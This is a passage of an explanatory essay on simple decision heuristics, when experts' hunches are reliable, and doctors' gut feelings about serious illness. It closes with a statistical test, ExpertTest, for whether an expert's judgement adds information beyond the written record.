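An even simpler rule is the recognition heuristic, under which you infer that if you have heard of only one of two things, that one scores higher on whatever you are comparing. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), asked a handful of Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger. About two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego, and so did all the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio.

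Familiarity with a city can indicate its size because newspapers write more about large cities. For German cities, population correlated .70 with the number of articles in the Chicago Tribune. The number of articles correlated .79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised the city, and recognition correlated .60 with population.

A person who knows less can sometimes do better. Suppose someone recognises 50 of 100 cities. She recognises exactly one city in about half of all pairs, and we assume she is right in 80% of these. In about a quarter of pairs she recognises neither city and guesses. In the remaining quarter she recognises both, and her other knowledge makes her right 60% of the time. Overall she gets nearly 68% right. Her sister, who recognises all 100 cities and has the same success rate when she recognises both, gets 60%.

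The effect is small in real people. Students in Chicago were right about 71.4% of pairs of German cities and 71.1% of pairs of American ones, even though they knew much more about America. In another experiment, 16 residents of Munich saw the names of American cities repeatedly over four weeks. They began to favour names they knew only from the experiment, and their accuracy on repeated questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. With so few participants this is weak evidence, but it suggests that familiarity misleads when it comes from an irrelevant source.

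### Bias, variance and the amount of data

The statistical argument for simple rules starts from a formula like the one for errors in judgement:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Suppose many people learn to predict something by the same method, each from a different sample of past cases. Bias and variance mean the same as they did for the flat-hunter's five scores, except that the predictions now vary because people saw different cases. Irreducible noise is chance in the outcome that no method can predict. It is the same for every method, so we can ignore it when comparing them.

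Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, so its error (squared bias plus variance) is 4 + 1 = 5. A flexible model has no bias, but its variance is 9 because it has many weights to estimate and picks up accidental patterns in the sample. Its error is therefore 9, and the simple rule is more accurate. If both methods had ten times as much data, and variance fell in proportion, the simple rule's error would be 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 and the flexible model's would be 0.9. The two errors would be equal, at 4.5, with twice the original amount of data.

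Gigerenzer and Brighton show something similar with made-up temperatures that follow a cubic curve over the year. When fitted to 30 noisy readings, a quadratic curve predicts better than a tenth-degree curve, even though only the tenth-degree curve can match the true pattern.

The subtitle of their paper, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", is a little misleading about take-the-best. They compared it with a variant that recalculates each cue's validity after taking the earlier cues into account. Take-the-best won in one artificial environment and lost in another, where the cues were unrelated to each other. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and the whole difference came from variance. A simple rule can therefore have higher variance than a more complex one, and how the cues relate to each other matters as well as the number of cases.

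The relative importance of the cues matters too. If the proper weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues together can never outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best gives the same answers as a full weighted sum. If the weights are about equal, take-the-best may follow one cue even when three others that are nearly as good favor the other option.

### Contests with regression and machine learning

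A fair comparison tests each method on different cases from those it learned from. Gigerenzer and Brighton report such a comparison across 20 data sets on subjects from biology to economics, including the dropout rates of Chicago high schools. Regression fitted the known cases best, but take-the-best predicted new cases best on average. It used 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

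Nick Chater and colleagues then tested take-the-best on the German cities against more powerful methods, including a neural network and a decision-tree program. It matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Brighton pointed out that the test had included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that memorise them. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size. He found much the same in most of the 20 data sets.

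These data sets are small by current standards, and their yes-or-no cues were often simplified from finer measurements. Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed one of them, on the sale prices of 22 houses, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). Take-the-best beat regression when both learned from 20 pairs of houses, but regression won when they learned from 100.

### Ignoring information or giving it less weight

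Parpart and colleagues also asked whether ignoring information is ever the best policy. In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a prior, her expectation before seeing any data, and revises it as data come in. She needs more data to change her mind when her prior is stronger.

They built one model that assumes the learner already knows which way each cue points and has a prior that pulls all the cue weights towards zero. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink but also become more alike. When it is infinitely strong, the weights are equal, so the learner just counts the cues in favour of each option. A second model has a prior against using correlations between cues. When that prior is infinitely strong, a learner who follows the cue with the largest predicted effect is using take-the-best. With no prior, this model gives the same answers as ordinary regression.

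Each heuristic is thus one end of a scale, with regression at or near the other. In all 20 data sets, the most accurate predictions came from somewhere in between, where the learner uses all the information but relies on it less than regression would. This contradicts Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that minds would gain nothing from more complex strategies even if those strategies took no extra effort, but it is consistent with their comparisons, in which a rule that ignored information beat a method that relied on it too much.

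Parpart and colleagues found that regression beat simple counting when both methods were given the direction of each cue. Regression probably lost some earlier comparisons because it got a cue's direction wrong in a small sample. They also showed that a setting between the two methods can do better than either, though a person with little experience would still have to find it.

### When longer reasoning hurts AI systems

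Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can vary the length of that reasoning and measure how accuracy changes. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens (words or parts of words), then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000 tokens. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes this rise and fall as a common finding. It also notes that wrong answers often follow longer reasoning than right ones, but hard questions may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

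Whether longer reasoning helps seems to depend on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length did better than ordinary models on four of six benchmarks, but worse on a logic test that mainly rewards pattern recognition (54.1% versus 58.4%). In *BrainBench* (2026), longer reasoning helped with questions about a speaker's social meaning, but hurt with some trick wordings and simple physics, where a model's first answer was sometimes right. Longer reasoning does not always help with social questions, however. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what other people believe or intend, and found that moderate reasoning worked best and that limiting its length reduced errors.

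In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) proposes that the advantage of a simple rule depends on whether the reasoner knows how reliable its evidence is. He argues mathematically that a reasoner who doesn't know this can do best by stopping after a few good cues, and that under stricter conditions this amounts to take-the-best. He tested seven models on 45 questions, collecting 7,875 answers. On questions such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5). It caused no such loss on similar questions with definite answers. The effect was weaker in the two most advanced models and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Open-ended dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the size of the drop depends partly on how he scored them.

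*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), however, found few significant losses of accuracy when it compared one family of models with and without reasoning. Researchers also disagree about why reasoning lowers accuracy when it does. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes one explanation, that errors build up with each step, and proposes another, that the model's capacity for attention runs out. Neither is the bias–variance argument, and a longer chain of reasoning may just go over the same cues again rather than add new ones. These experiments support the idea that more thinking can hurt, but they do little to confirm Gigerenzer's explanation of why.

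### Do people use these rules?

A simulation can show that a rule would work without showing that anyone follows it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein acknowledged in 1996 that they were assuming people reason this way, and later experiments tested the assumption.

In one study, 22 students in Chicago were asked which of two cities was larger, and they chose a city they recognised over one they didn't in an average of 90% of cases. Oppenheimer (2003) objected that people who recognise Berlin usually also know that it is large, so almost any theory would predict the same choices. Goldstein and Gigerenzer had tried to rule this out by teaching students that certain well-known cities had no top football team, which is a sign of a smaller city. The students still chose those cities over unfamiliar ones 92% of the time, but they might already have known that the cities were large, so this result doesn't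 answer the objection.

Tobias Richter and Pamela Späth taught Germans which American cities had international airports. Participants chose a recognised city only 82% of the time when they knew it had no airport, compared with at least 95% in other conditions. Richter and Späth concluded that people combine recognition with other knowledge. Gigerenzer and Brighton looked at each participant separately and found that most followed recognition every time or all but once, while a minority did something else. An average can hide such differences, and the rule seems to describe many people but not everyone.

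The evidence on take-the-best is also mixed. Ben Newell and colleagues found that people followed its individual steps in 75% to 92% of cases, but only a third of people followed all of them nearly every time. In another experiment, only three of 16 people looked up cues in order of validity after 60 practice trials. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that nobody could have learned the order in that time, because two of the cues had validities of .70 and .69, and telling them apart would take at least 100 trials.

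That criticism of the experiment is fair, but it also raises a doubt about take-the-best, since people rarely get 100 clear trials in ordinary life. However, the order of the cues may not matter much. In the 1996 simulations, looking up cues in random order lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

People whose choices match a heuristic may be using something more complex that usually gives the same answers. Parpart and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open whether people use the heuristics or one of the intermediate models.

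### Knowing which rule fits

People also need a way to arrive at the right rule for the situation. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe three influences, which they think work mostly without awareness. Memory limits the options, since nobody can use the recognition heuristic on two familiar names. Feedback strengthens rules that have worked before. And people respond to some extent to the structure of the environment. Rüdiger Pohl asked participants about Swiss cities, for which recognition is a good guide to population (validity .86) but useless for judging the distance to Interlaken, in the centre of the country (.51). Participants adjusted only partly, with 89% relying on recognition for population and 54% still relying on it for distance.

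When a problem is new, many people wait until two cues agree before deciding, which works fairly well if they don't know which cues are best. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a computational model of how people might discover different heuristics.

Simple rules have their greatest advantage when a person has seen few cases, but that person also has little evidence about which rule to use. A suitable rule must then come from another source, such as experience with similar problems, advice or evolution. Wild rats, for instance, prefer food that they have smelled on another rat's breath, even if that rat is ill. This protects them from poison without any rat having to test the rule against alternatives. Inherited and borrowed rules can fail when the environment changes, and only some occupations give feedback that would correct them.

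The useful information behind a gut reaction may lie in how well a simple rule fits its environment, which the person never considers. A Chicago student who guesses that a German city she has heard of is larger than one she hasn't will be right about 80% of the time. The rule works largely because newspapers mention larger cities more often, but she need not know this and can only say that the name sounds familiar. An analyst who judged her answer by her reasons would probably dismiss it, but checking how often familiar cities are larger would be a better test.

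The same check could count against a reaction. Suppose the flat-hunter warms to a flat because she has heard of the street. Her feeling of familiarity is a good sign if friends have mentioned the street as a pleasant place to live, but a bad one if she knows the name from reports of burglaries. The feeling may be the same in both cases, so her adviser should try to find out where she heard the name.

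## When are experts' hunches reliable?

Experts should have better hunches than other people, since they have seen more cases and had longer to learn which cues matter. Psychologists who study experts have drawn very different conclusions about how far to trust those hunches. Gary Klein studied professionals such as fire commanders and came to admire their intuition, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement and was suspicious of it. The two worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) report that they agreed on most questions about when to trust a hunch, and that their sharpest differences were emotional.

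### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues asked how the commanders of fire crews make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. They expected a commander to narrow the choice to two plans and compare those, but most commanders thought of only one. Klein calls his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. It has three steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as similar to earlier ones, and a plausible plan comes to mind.
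2. He imagines carrying out the plan to see whether it would work here.
3. If it would, he goes ahead. If he finds a flaw, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't easily fix it, he tries the next most plausible plan in the same way.

Suppose a fire commander sees smoke pouring from a kitchen and immediately thinks of sending his crew through the front door. As he pictures this, he realises they would have to cross a floor the fire may have weakened, so he sends them round the back. His first idea was a gut reaction, which he then checked by deliberate thought.

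According to the model, the first idea is usually good because commanders have learned many patterns over ten years or more, partly from fires they have only imagined or talked about. Chess masters may know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He meant much more than the recognition heuristic, which requires only that a name sound familiar.

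Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers asked them about particular incidents in detail and compiled a list of cues from their answers. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a textbook would have been a poor guide to whether the nurses' hunches had a basis. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used the cues to train new staff.

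Stories like these show how an expert's hunch could work, but they do not show how often hunches are right. A nurse may remember the baby whose infection she spotted and forget several others she suspected were infected but who turned out to be fine. Researchers in Klein's tradition also usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, who may be impressed by the same memorable successes. *Expert decision-making in clinicians*, a 2025 study of urgent care, found that experts decide intuitively, much as experts do in other high-stakes work. It warns that deciding this way does not produce optimal solutions, even if it is the best people can do in the circumstances.

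### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes ranging from success at university to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about health and behaviour with those of formulas. Formulas did better in 63 of them, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Clinicians' training and experience made no measurable difference. In the eight studies where clinicians did better, the only consistent feature was that the clinicians had more data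 than the formula.

One reason formulas do well is that they always give the same answer to the same case. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much this matters. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from the results of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighted the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

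A formula that reproduces a clinician's usual weighting can be more accurate than the clinician herself. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so if her squared bias is 4 and the variance of her judgements is 5, her error is 9. The formula has the same squared bias but removes most of the variance, so its error is lower.

It would also lose anything useful she noticed in a particular patient that wasn't in the test scores. Goldberg's clinicians judged from the scores, so they had little chance to notice anything else. His experiment is good evidence that people are inconsistent when they combine recorded facts, but we can learn little from it about whether they notice facts that nobody recorded. Meehl's studies are stronger evidence against the experts, who had extra information and still predicted less accurately than formulas. Even so, an expert who predicts less accurately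 than a formula may know something that would improve the formula.

Kahneman and Klein argue that these results mostly come from situations where all the cues are weak. Statistical analysis finds weak cues better than people do, and a formula then uses them every time. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition that found clinicians missing a strong cue. Formulas also beat people at highly predictable tasks, such as running an airport train, because people's attention occasionally lapses. But a formula needs a measurable outcome, a good list of variables and many similar past cases, which a commander outside a burning house usually does not have. Lenders do have them for personal loans, and formulas have made their decisions faster and fairer. A formula can also go out of date if conditions change.

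### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition can develop only where the environment contains valid cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. Learning them takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

A cue is valid if it has a stable relationship with what happens next. The expert does not have to know what the cue is, but an observer must be able, in principle, to identify it. A building about to collapse very probably gives early signs. There are probably no such signs of a share's future price, because the current price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Long-term political forecasting also seems to lack valid cues. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for about fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. A cue can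 be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker players, for example, can become highly skilled even though they still lose many hands.

The amount of practice required also varies. A child needs only a few examples to tell dogs from cats, while becoming a chess master takes an estimated 10,000 hours. Even an experienced firefighter may have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its supports is damaged.

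Meeting these conditions does not guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn but paid too much attention to how a player looked. It can also be hard to tell in advance whether an environment has valid cues, and Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that Tetlock's result was not obvious when he began. Calling an environment valid just because its experts have succeeded would be circular, so an adviser needs independent evidence, such as a study that identifies the cues or a record of past hunches and their outcomes.

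### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes his example of a meteorologist, who knows a lot about weather systems and is well placed to develop accurate intuitions. If she forecasts rain for tomorrow, she knows by tomorrow evening whether she was right.

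One of Hogarth's examples of a wicked learning environment is the hospital ward of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Anyone who counted only his correct predictions would have thought his record was excellent.

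Accurate feedback can also mislead people when they learn in one setting and work in another. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes a later paper on kind and wicked environments that separates the setting in which people learn from the one in which they apply what they have learned. A doctor who trained in a hospital, where many patients are seriously ill, may misjudge patients in a village surgery, where few are.

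The flat-hunter learns in a fairly wicked environment, because she finds out what a flat is like to live in only if she rents it. If she has turned down a dozen flats because she recoiled in the hall, she doesn't know how many of them were dry. She may have learned to recognise damp from the few flats she did rent, but she can't have learned from them how often she turns down a good one.

### Confidence and patchy skill

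People don't necessarily feel surer of their good hunches than of their bad ones. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

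Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if that information is poor. A manager who hears from three people that an applicant is brilliant will feel surer than if she had heard it from one, although all three may be repeating the same rumour. People also can't tell by introspection whether a hunch comes from long experience or from a crude shortcut. Experts are often good at noticing that a situation is unusual, but they have no comparable ability to judge their own hunches.

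The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studied. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, usually refuse to give opinions outside their field. They work with standard methods and soon find out about their mistakes, which may have taught them where their competence ends.

Skill can also vary from task to task within one job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and regard as normal. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations. He listed livestock judges, test pilots and accountants among those who showed real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors among those who did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at sensing fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Genuine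 evidence of skill at one task can make such people overconfident about another. A psychotherapist may see within the hour how a patient responds to a remark, but seldom learn how the patient is doing ten years later.

### Doctors' gut feelings about cancer

Family doctors' work is only partly suited to developing reliable hunches. Serious illness often has real early signs, and a doctor who sees thirty patients a day gets a lot of practice. But most patients recover whatever the doctor does, and the rare serious case may turn up in a hospital weeks later, so the doctor may not find out whether a hunch was right.

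Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues (2009), in *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, held group discussions with 28 Dutch GPs. The doctors described a sense of alarm, that something is wrong although they have no objective grounds for it, and a sense of reassurance, that they know what to do even without a diagnosis. They felt alarm when a patient did not fit the picture they expected from the illness or from knowing the person. Some said that emotions interfered, and one believed that his gut feeling stopped working when he was angry with a patient. Another had sent a man to hospital without clear evidence of a heart attack and had been right. He said he would not care if the next four patients he referred had nothing wrong with them. Those referrals may be justified if the approach catches a heart attack, but a doctor who remembers his successes and dismisses his mistakes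 in this way will find it hard to learn how often his alarms are false.

Some expert hunches come more from teaching than from experience. *Attributing non-specific symptoms to cancer in general practice*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which GPs said an unusual case of deep vein thrombosis would automatically make them suspect cancer, because their training had stressed the connection.

The four cancer studies that Friedemann Smith and colleagues pooled gave an odds ratio of 4.24 (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94), but their results differed widely:

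| Patients | Cancer when the GP had the feeling | Cancer when the GP did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice, Denmark | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | 22 of 4,262 (0.5%) | 6.22 |
| General practice, Norway | 58 of 1,515 (3.8%) | 24 of 3,854 (0.6%) | 6.35 |
| Abdominal symptoms, six countries | 64 of 1,097 (5.8%) | 65 of 5,167 (1.3%) | 4.86 |
| Already on a cancer referral pathway, Denmark | 69 of 287 (24.0%) | 138 of 982 (14.1%) | 1.94 |

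I², which estimates the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 87%. Leaving out the referral study reduced it to zero and raised the odds ratio to 5.43. The patients in that study had all worried their GP enough to be referred, so there were fewer differences between them for a gut feeling to pick up. It was also the only one of the four studies to use the term "gut feeling"; the others used "suspicion" or "intuition". A GP who suspects cancer because a patient is coughing blood can state the reason, so the larger odds ratios in the other studies may partly reflect ordinary reasoning.

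The pooled odds ratio, which does not account for what was already in the notes, is similar to that of some single symptoms, such as weight loss (4.3 for lung cancer). In the Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients they had a feeling about and only 30.6% of the others, and doctors who look harder will find more cancers, at least within a limited period.

Experience may make gut feelings more accurate. Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe a Dutch study of patients whom GPs referred on a gut feeling. Among those referred by GPs with more than 15 years' experience, 43% had a cancer diagnosis within three months, compared with 26% among those referred by less experienced GPs. But these percentages cover only referred patients, so a doctor could achieve a higher one by referring only the most obvious cases and missing others.

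### The Spanish study

Another study covered serious disease of all kinds. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish GPs to fill in a gut-feelings questionnaire after seeing patients with a new complaint, 1,487 patients in all. The GPs reported alarm in 22% of consultations and reassurance in 75%. The researchers then checked medical records for new diagnoses of cancer or other serious disease. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers after two months:

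| GP's feeling | Serious disease | No serious disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 38 | 272 | 310 |
| Reassurance | 26 | 1,049 | 1,075 |

GPs felt alarm about 38 of the 64 patients who were seriously ill, a sensitivity of 59%, and felt reassured about the other 26. The specificity, the share of the other patients who did not prompt alarm, was 79%. The predictive values are more useful to a doctor deciding what to do. Of the patients who caused alarm, 12% turned out to have a serious disease. Of those who caused reassurance, about 98% did not, but neither did more than 95% of all the patients. The risk among patients who caused reassurance was therefore roughly half the overall risk, 2.4% compared with 4.6%.

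The odds of serious disease were 5.3 times higher with alarm than with reassurance, after adjustment for the patient's age and sex, the type and length of the visit, and whether the patient had any of a list of symptoms associated with cancer. The feeling therefore carried information beyond those few facts. But the adjustment treated all the symptoms alike, so a cough counted the same as coughing blood, and about 60% of patients had at least one symptom on the list. A fuller record of symptoms and examination findings might have accounted for much more of the link.

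The alarm may also have led to some of the diagnoses by prompting more tests. Over the next six months, GPs ordered laboratory tests for 62% of the patients who had alarmed them and 41% of the others. Only nine of the 116 serious diseases found in that time were cancers, too few to draw conclusions about cancer alone.

Irrelevant things may have influenced the doctors. They felt alarm in 30% of consultations held in a language other than their own, compared with 20% of the rest. They could have mistaken the feeling of not quite understanding a patient for a feeling that the patient was ill, though it may also be sensible to worry more when you can't follow a patient's story well.

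### Sick children

The study led by Ann Van den Bruel gives the best evidence that a doctor's gut feeling can add something. Acting on it might have caught two of six missed cases, with 44 false alarms. The study included 3,890 children in Belgium, according to a 2020 review by Carter, Roland and colleagues, *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, which covers what affects how soon seriously ill children reach hospital. The doctors had taken a history and examined the children before deciding that the illness was not serious, so in those two cases the feeling contained something that their considered judgement had left out.

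There were only six missed cases. The feeling may also have come from things that a better form would record, since it was more common when the child looked or breathed abnormally, or when the parents said the illness was unlike any before.

Turnbull and colleagues had much fuller records for the 2018 English cohort of children with coughs. The link between gut feeling and hospital admission disappeared once they took account of wheeze and chest recession, in which the skin pulls in around the ribs as a child struggles to breathe. For admissions within a week, which are more likely to reflect how ill the child was at the visit, the odds ratio fell from 4.20 to 1.62 after adjustment, with an uncertainty range of 0.83 to 3.14. Gut feeling could therefore still add a useful amount of information.

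The two studies measured different feelings. English clinicians reported a gut feeling for 20% of children, many of them obviously unwell, while the Belgian study focused on the about 3% whose doctors felt uneasy even though their symptoms and signs looked mild. The English clinicians also reported their gut feeling at the end of a form, just after recording the child's symptoms and signs, which may be why the feeling added so little to the information already there.

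Treatment also complicates the comparison, because the English clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the others. If antibiotics kept some children out of hospital, some correct feelings would look like false alarms, the reverse of what happened to the typhoid doctor. Turnbull and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because two studies found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions for such infections. They suspect that some clinicians trust a gut feeling too much when it stands in for signs they could assess directly.

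In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019) found something similar among 162 feverish children at a hospital in Riga. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 23 of the 46 children who had serious bacterial infections and 19 of the 116 who did not. For 21 of those 23 children, the doctor had also ticked a recognised danger sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath. A checklist of danger signs would therefore have flagged nearly all of the 23, although the gut feeling could still have helped doctors judge how much a sign mattered.

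It is also hard to tell from the Riga figures whether senior doctors have better instincts. Nine of the 14 alarms raised by qualified paediatricians were correct, compared with 14 of 28 for doctors still in training. But the paediatricians had no gut feeling about 14 of their 23 seriously ill patients, while the trainees missed nine of 23. The senior doctors may have been more cautious about raising an alarm without being any better at spotting illness.

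These studies suggest that a doctor's gut feeling adds less when the written record is more complete. The evidence is not conclusive, because the studies also differ in their patients and their definitions of a gut feeling. The pattern does fit with GPs' accounts of noticing a patient's posture or colour, because a feeling based on such details would be most useful when they go unrecorded.

### Combining a hunch with a formula

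Some researchers include the doctor's gut feeling in a formula rather than choosing between the two. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for sick children with four items: the clinician's gut feeling, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged between 12 and 30 months. If none is present, a serious infection is very unlikely. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%, but these figures don't show how much the gut feeling contributes.

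Surgeons' overall impressions seem to add a little to formal risk scores. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a 2025 review, found several studies in which the two combined predicted complications better than either alone, though the improvements were generally small. In one study, researchers had tuned the combined score on the same patients they used to test it, which gave it an unfair advantage. Formulas that include an expert's impression may also work less well in a hospital where the staff have less experience.

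Doctors still have to decide what to do when a feeling conflicts with their diagnosis. *A Reflective Verbalization Strategy to Trigger Alternative Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2025) describes a doctor who diagnosed a 30-year-old man with an intestinal infection. The doctor felt something was wrong but sent the man home because he could not say what. The patient later lost consciousness and turned out to have toxic shock syndrome. This is a single case recalled with hindsight, and doctors are unlikely to write up the many patients who worried them and then recovered.

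An uneasy doctor can act on the feeling without abandoning the diagnosis. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest examining the patient again carefully, asking a colleague, or telling the family which changes should bring them back. These steps take little effort, so they can be worthwhile even if the feeling is usually a false alarm.

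## How can one test whether a hunch adds information?

Suppose a hospital has years of records showing what its doctors suspected and what happened to their patients. Comparing the accuracy of the doctors' hunches with that of a formula can give the wrong answer about whether the hunches add information.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why with a made-up example in which the outcome is

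Y = X + U + error

X stands for the recorded facts, such as test results, and U for something only the expert notices, such as a patient's colour. The algorithm sees only X, so the best it can do is to predict that Y will equal X. The expert sees both but uses them crudely. She reports

sign(X) + sign(U) + error

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and the error is her own inconsistency. In their simulation, the algorithm's mean squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67.

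A second, hypothetical expert never notices U and reports only sign(X) + error. Her mean squared error is also 2.67, so we can't tell the two experts apart by comparing their accuracy. But only the first expert's report can improve the algorithm. If we subtract sign(X) from that report and add a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction, the algorithm's error falls from 1.33 to about 1.21. Doing the same with the second expert's report would only add noise.

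A test for added information starts by assuming that the judgement contains none. This assumption is the null hypothesis:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Here Ŷ is the expert's judgement, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Statisticians call this relationship conditional independence. If it holds, then among patients with identical records, those the doctor worried about are no more likely to be ill than the others. If they are more likely to be ill, the doctor's judgement contains information that no algorithm could work out from those records.

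### ExpertTest

Adjusting an odds ratio for recorded facts, as the study of English children with coughs did, requires assumptions about how those facts combine. Alur and colleagues' method, ExpertTest, avoids this by comparing similar cases directly:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two judgements but leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
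4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled judgements did better than the real ones, deciding ties by a coin toss. This share is, very nearly, the p-value, the probability that an expert with no added information would do this well by chance.

If the judgement adds nothing to the record, it shouldn't matter which of two matching patients it belongs to, and the real judgements should do no better than the shuffled ones. Here is a tiny example with four pairs of children:

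| Pair with the same record | First child | Second child | Errors as recorded | Errors if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Doctor worried, child ill | Not worried, well | 0 | 2 |
| B | Doctor worried, child ill | Not worried, well | 0 | 2 |
| C | Not worried, well | Doctor worried, child ill | 0 | 2 |
| D | Doctor worried, child ill | Doctor worried, child well | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made one error. Swapping A, B or C adds two errors each, while swapping D changes nothing because she was worried about both children. No shuffle can produce fewer errors than the real judgements, but one in eight will produce the same number, because the coins leave A, B and C unswapped that often. Counting half of those ties against the doctor gives a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they reject the null hypothesis. One more pair like A would lower it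 to about 0.03.

Poorly matched pairs can make the test find added information where there is none. If one child in a pair is two and the other is ten, the doctor may judge them differently because of their ages, which are already in the record. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three recorded facts and an expert who knew nothing else. When they paired all 500, the test wrongly found added information every time.

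Using only the closest pairs reduces this risk but makes real knowledge harder to detect. In another simulation, each pair contained one positive and one negative outcome, and the expert told them apart 70% of the time. The test detected her knowledge about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40. So a small study that finds no added information is weak evidence that there is none.

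### Doctors and internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to one of three American emergency departments with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including blood test results, pulse and whether the patient fainted. The researchers treated the emergency doctor's choice to hospitalise a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital with bleeding within 30 days of being sent home.

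The doctors hospitalised 86% of the patients, though only about 42% had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would have caught 98% of the patients with bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. Judged by accuracy alone, the doctors seem to add little, but ExpertTest gave a different answer:

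| Pairs of patients | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The patients in each pair had identical values on the nine facts, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row. In 44 of the 1,000 pairs, the doctors hospitalised one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of these 44, the patient with the bad outcome was the one they had hospitalised.

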